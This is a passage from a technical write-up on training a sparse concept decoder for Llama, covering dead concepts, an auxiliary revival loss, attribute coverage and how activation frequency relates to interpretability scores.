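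Coverage measures whether the layer has, for each of a set of known user attributes, a concept that detects it. A test for marital status, for example, might use a threshold on a single concept to separate married users from divorced ones. The score for each attribute is the accuracy of the best concept on held-out examples.

Without the extra loss, the average interpretability score levelled off on longer runs, and coverage fell as training went from 36 to 72 million tokens. With the loss, both kept rising over that range.

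Part of the rise in the average could come from having fewer inactive concepts. If active concepts score 0.5 on average and inactive ones 0.2, the overall average is 0.40 when a third of the concepts are inactive and 0.47 when a tenth are, even though the active concepts are no better. Poor concepts cannot lower coverage, because it uses only the best concept for each attribute.

Even with the loss that keeps concepts active, both measures began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens. Autoencoders that Huang and colleagues trained to preserve Llama's predictions instead of its activations also leveled off. Ordinary autoencoders with k = 50 kept improving and overtook the Predictive Concept Decoder after 36 million tokens. The plateau therefore probably comes from the training objective. The researchers suggest that prediction may be too easy a task for the encoder to keep learning from.

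### Whether the revived concepts are duplicates

The extra loss does not push two dead concepts apart. In the example, the rows of B and C start at right angles to each other. After eleven steps on the same input, they are (0.22, 0.53) and (0.42, 0.33), with a cosine similarity of 0.87, and B has just overtaken A.

Real training uses many inputs, and the loss pulls each inactive concept toward the inputs it already fits best, which should keep the concepts somewhat distinct. But with a third of the dictionary inactive, the loss selects 500 of about 10,900 inactive concepts for each token, so an average one is selected on about 1 token in 22. An average concept in the whole dictionary fires on only 1 token in 2,048. The pull therefore averages over a much wider range of text than a specific concept should respond to. If fewer than 500 concepts were inactive, the loss would pull all of them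 toward every input, and so toward the mean activation.

Once a concept fires, the prediction loss takes over training it and can give it a more specific role. It is less clear that the prediction loss would remove a duplicate concept. A duplicate wastes one of the 16 places on a token, but the prediction gradient reaches only the concepts that fired, so it doesn't indicate which silent concept would have been more useful there.

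Huang and colleagues do not measure how similar the revived concepts are to one another or to the live ones. The coverage result is some evidence that the revived concepts are not all duplicates, since exact copies of existing concepts would not help to identify more attributes. But the loss might have maintained coverage by reviving a few useful concepts while most of the others became near-copies. The test also covers only facts about users, a small part of what 32,768 concepts could represent. A more direct check would be to compare the encoder rows of revived concepts with those of concepts that never died.

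### Remedies that did not carry over

Before settling on this loss, Huang and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to give all encoder rows the same length before top-k selection, because longer rows produce higher scores. On the input (1, 1.5), for example, a concept with the row (2, 0) scores 2, while one with the row (0, 1) scores 1.5. With both rows at length 1, the first concept scores only 1 and the second ranks higher. If the rows of frequently selected concepts grew longer, those concepts could keep others from being selected. Normalizing the rows did not reduce the number of inactive concepts, so differences in row length were probably not the main cause.

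The second remedy was to lower k gradually at the start of training, as *Llama Scope* had done for its autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B. With k fixed at its final value of 50, some concepts in those autoencoders did not fire until halfway through training. *Llama Scope* therefore started k at 4,096, the number of entries in the activation vector, and lowered it to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. In a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, this means that 1 in 8 fires on each token at the start and 1 in 655 once k reaches 50. *Llama Scope* likens this to the warm-up of an L1 penalty.

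The team reports that dead concepts were rarely a problem in these autoencoders, by its standard of about 10% inactive, so it did not add a loss to revive them.

Huang and colleagues tried the same schedule, lowering k from 4,096 to 16 over the first tenth of training, and found that it did not help. They don't explain why, but the schedule may end too early. It protects concepts from early competition, but in a run of 72 million tokens it would end after about 7 million, and the Predictive Concept Decoder lost concepts over a long run. The final k is also lower than in *Llama Scope*, which gives each concept fewer chances to fire.

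Transluce did not try AuxK itself because it would have taken too much compute, so the paper cannot show whether AuxK would have produced better concepts. A prediction loss leaves no error vector for the dead concepts to reconstruct. To find out what those concepts could contribute, the decoder would have to process the passage again with them as input, which would double the number of forward and backward passes through a model with 8 billion parameters. The loss Transluce used instead needs only encoder scores, which are already available.

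### How activation frequency relates to interpretability

In the Predictive Concept Decoder, concepts that fire more often generally have higher interpretability scores, and many dead concepts score poorly. A dead concept can still be scored because its encoder row ranks inputs, even though the concept never makes the top k and so never fires.

A similar link appears in image models. *From What to How* (2025) trained top-k autoencoders with 30,000 concepts on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and rated each concept by the similarity of the 20 images that activated it most. Concepts that fired on more images tended to have higher ratings, but the rating was more closely related to how strongly a concept fired on its top five images.

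The link between frequency and interpretability does not extend to concepts that fire very often. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a network that predicts the structures of biological molecules, almost no concept in the high-frequency band had a clear meaning, so the researchers moved their main test to less frequent concepts. *Llama Scope* likewise aims for fewer than 2% of the concepts in its dictionary to fire on more than 10% of tokens. Interpretability therefore seems to be best at intermediate frequencies. With k = 16 and 32,768 concepts, few concepts in Transluce's layer can fire very often, which may be why their scores mostly rise with frequency.

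The scoring method may account for some of the relationship. Gao and colleagues found that one of their automated methods, which explains concepts using short patterns of words, easily explained concepts that fired on almost everything, even though these seemed less interpretable to people. A frequent concept can therefore score high because its activations are easy to predict rather than because it stands for one recognizable thing.

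Whether a model learns a rarely active concept also depends more on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, changing only the random starting weights. The concepts that fired least were the ones no other run found, and concepts found in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average. But many unshared concepts fired often, and some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had an interpretability score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Low frequency or absence from other runs is therefore a weak reason to discard a particular concept.

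Dead concepts could score low because they had nothing useful to represent, in which case reviving them would add little, or because they stopped learning too early. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic gave the second explanation for its ultra-low-frequency cluster, saying that the L1 penalty had silenced concepts before they found a useful direction. Transluce's layer has no such penalty, but a concept that always missed the top 16 would stop learning just as completely.

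The coverage results favor the second explanation for at least some concepts, since keeping concepts active preserved information that the layer otherwise lost. They do not show that a typical revived concept became meaningful, because the extra loss only makes a concept fire. The concept must then fire often enough to learn from the prediction loss. With 5 million tokens of training left, a revived concept of average frequency would fire about 2,400 times, but one that fires once in a million tokens would fire about five times. Both could count as active at the end of the run, though the rarer one would have had almost no training. Scoring the same concepts before and after revival would show how many had learned something.
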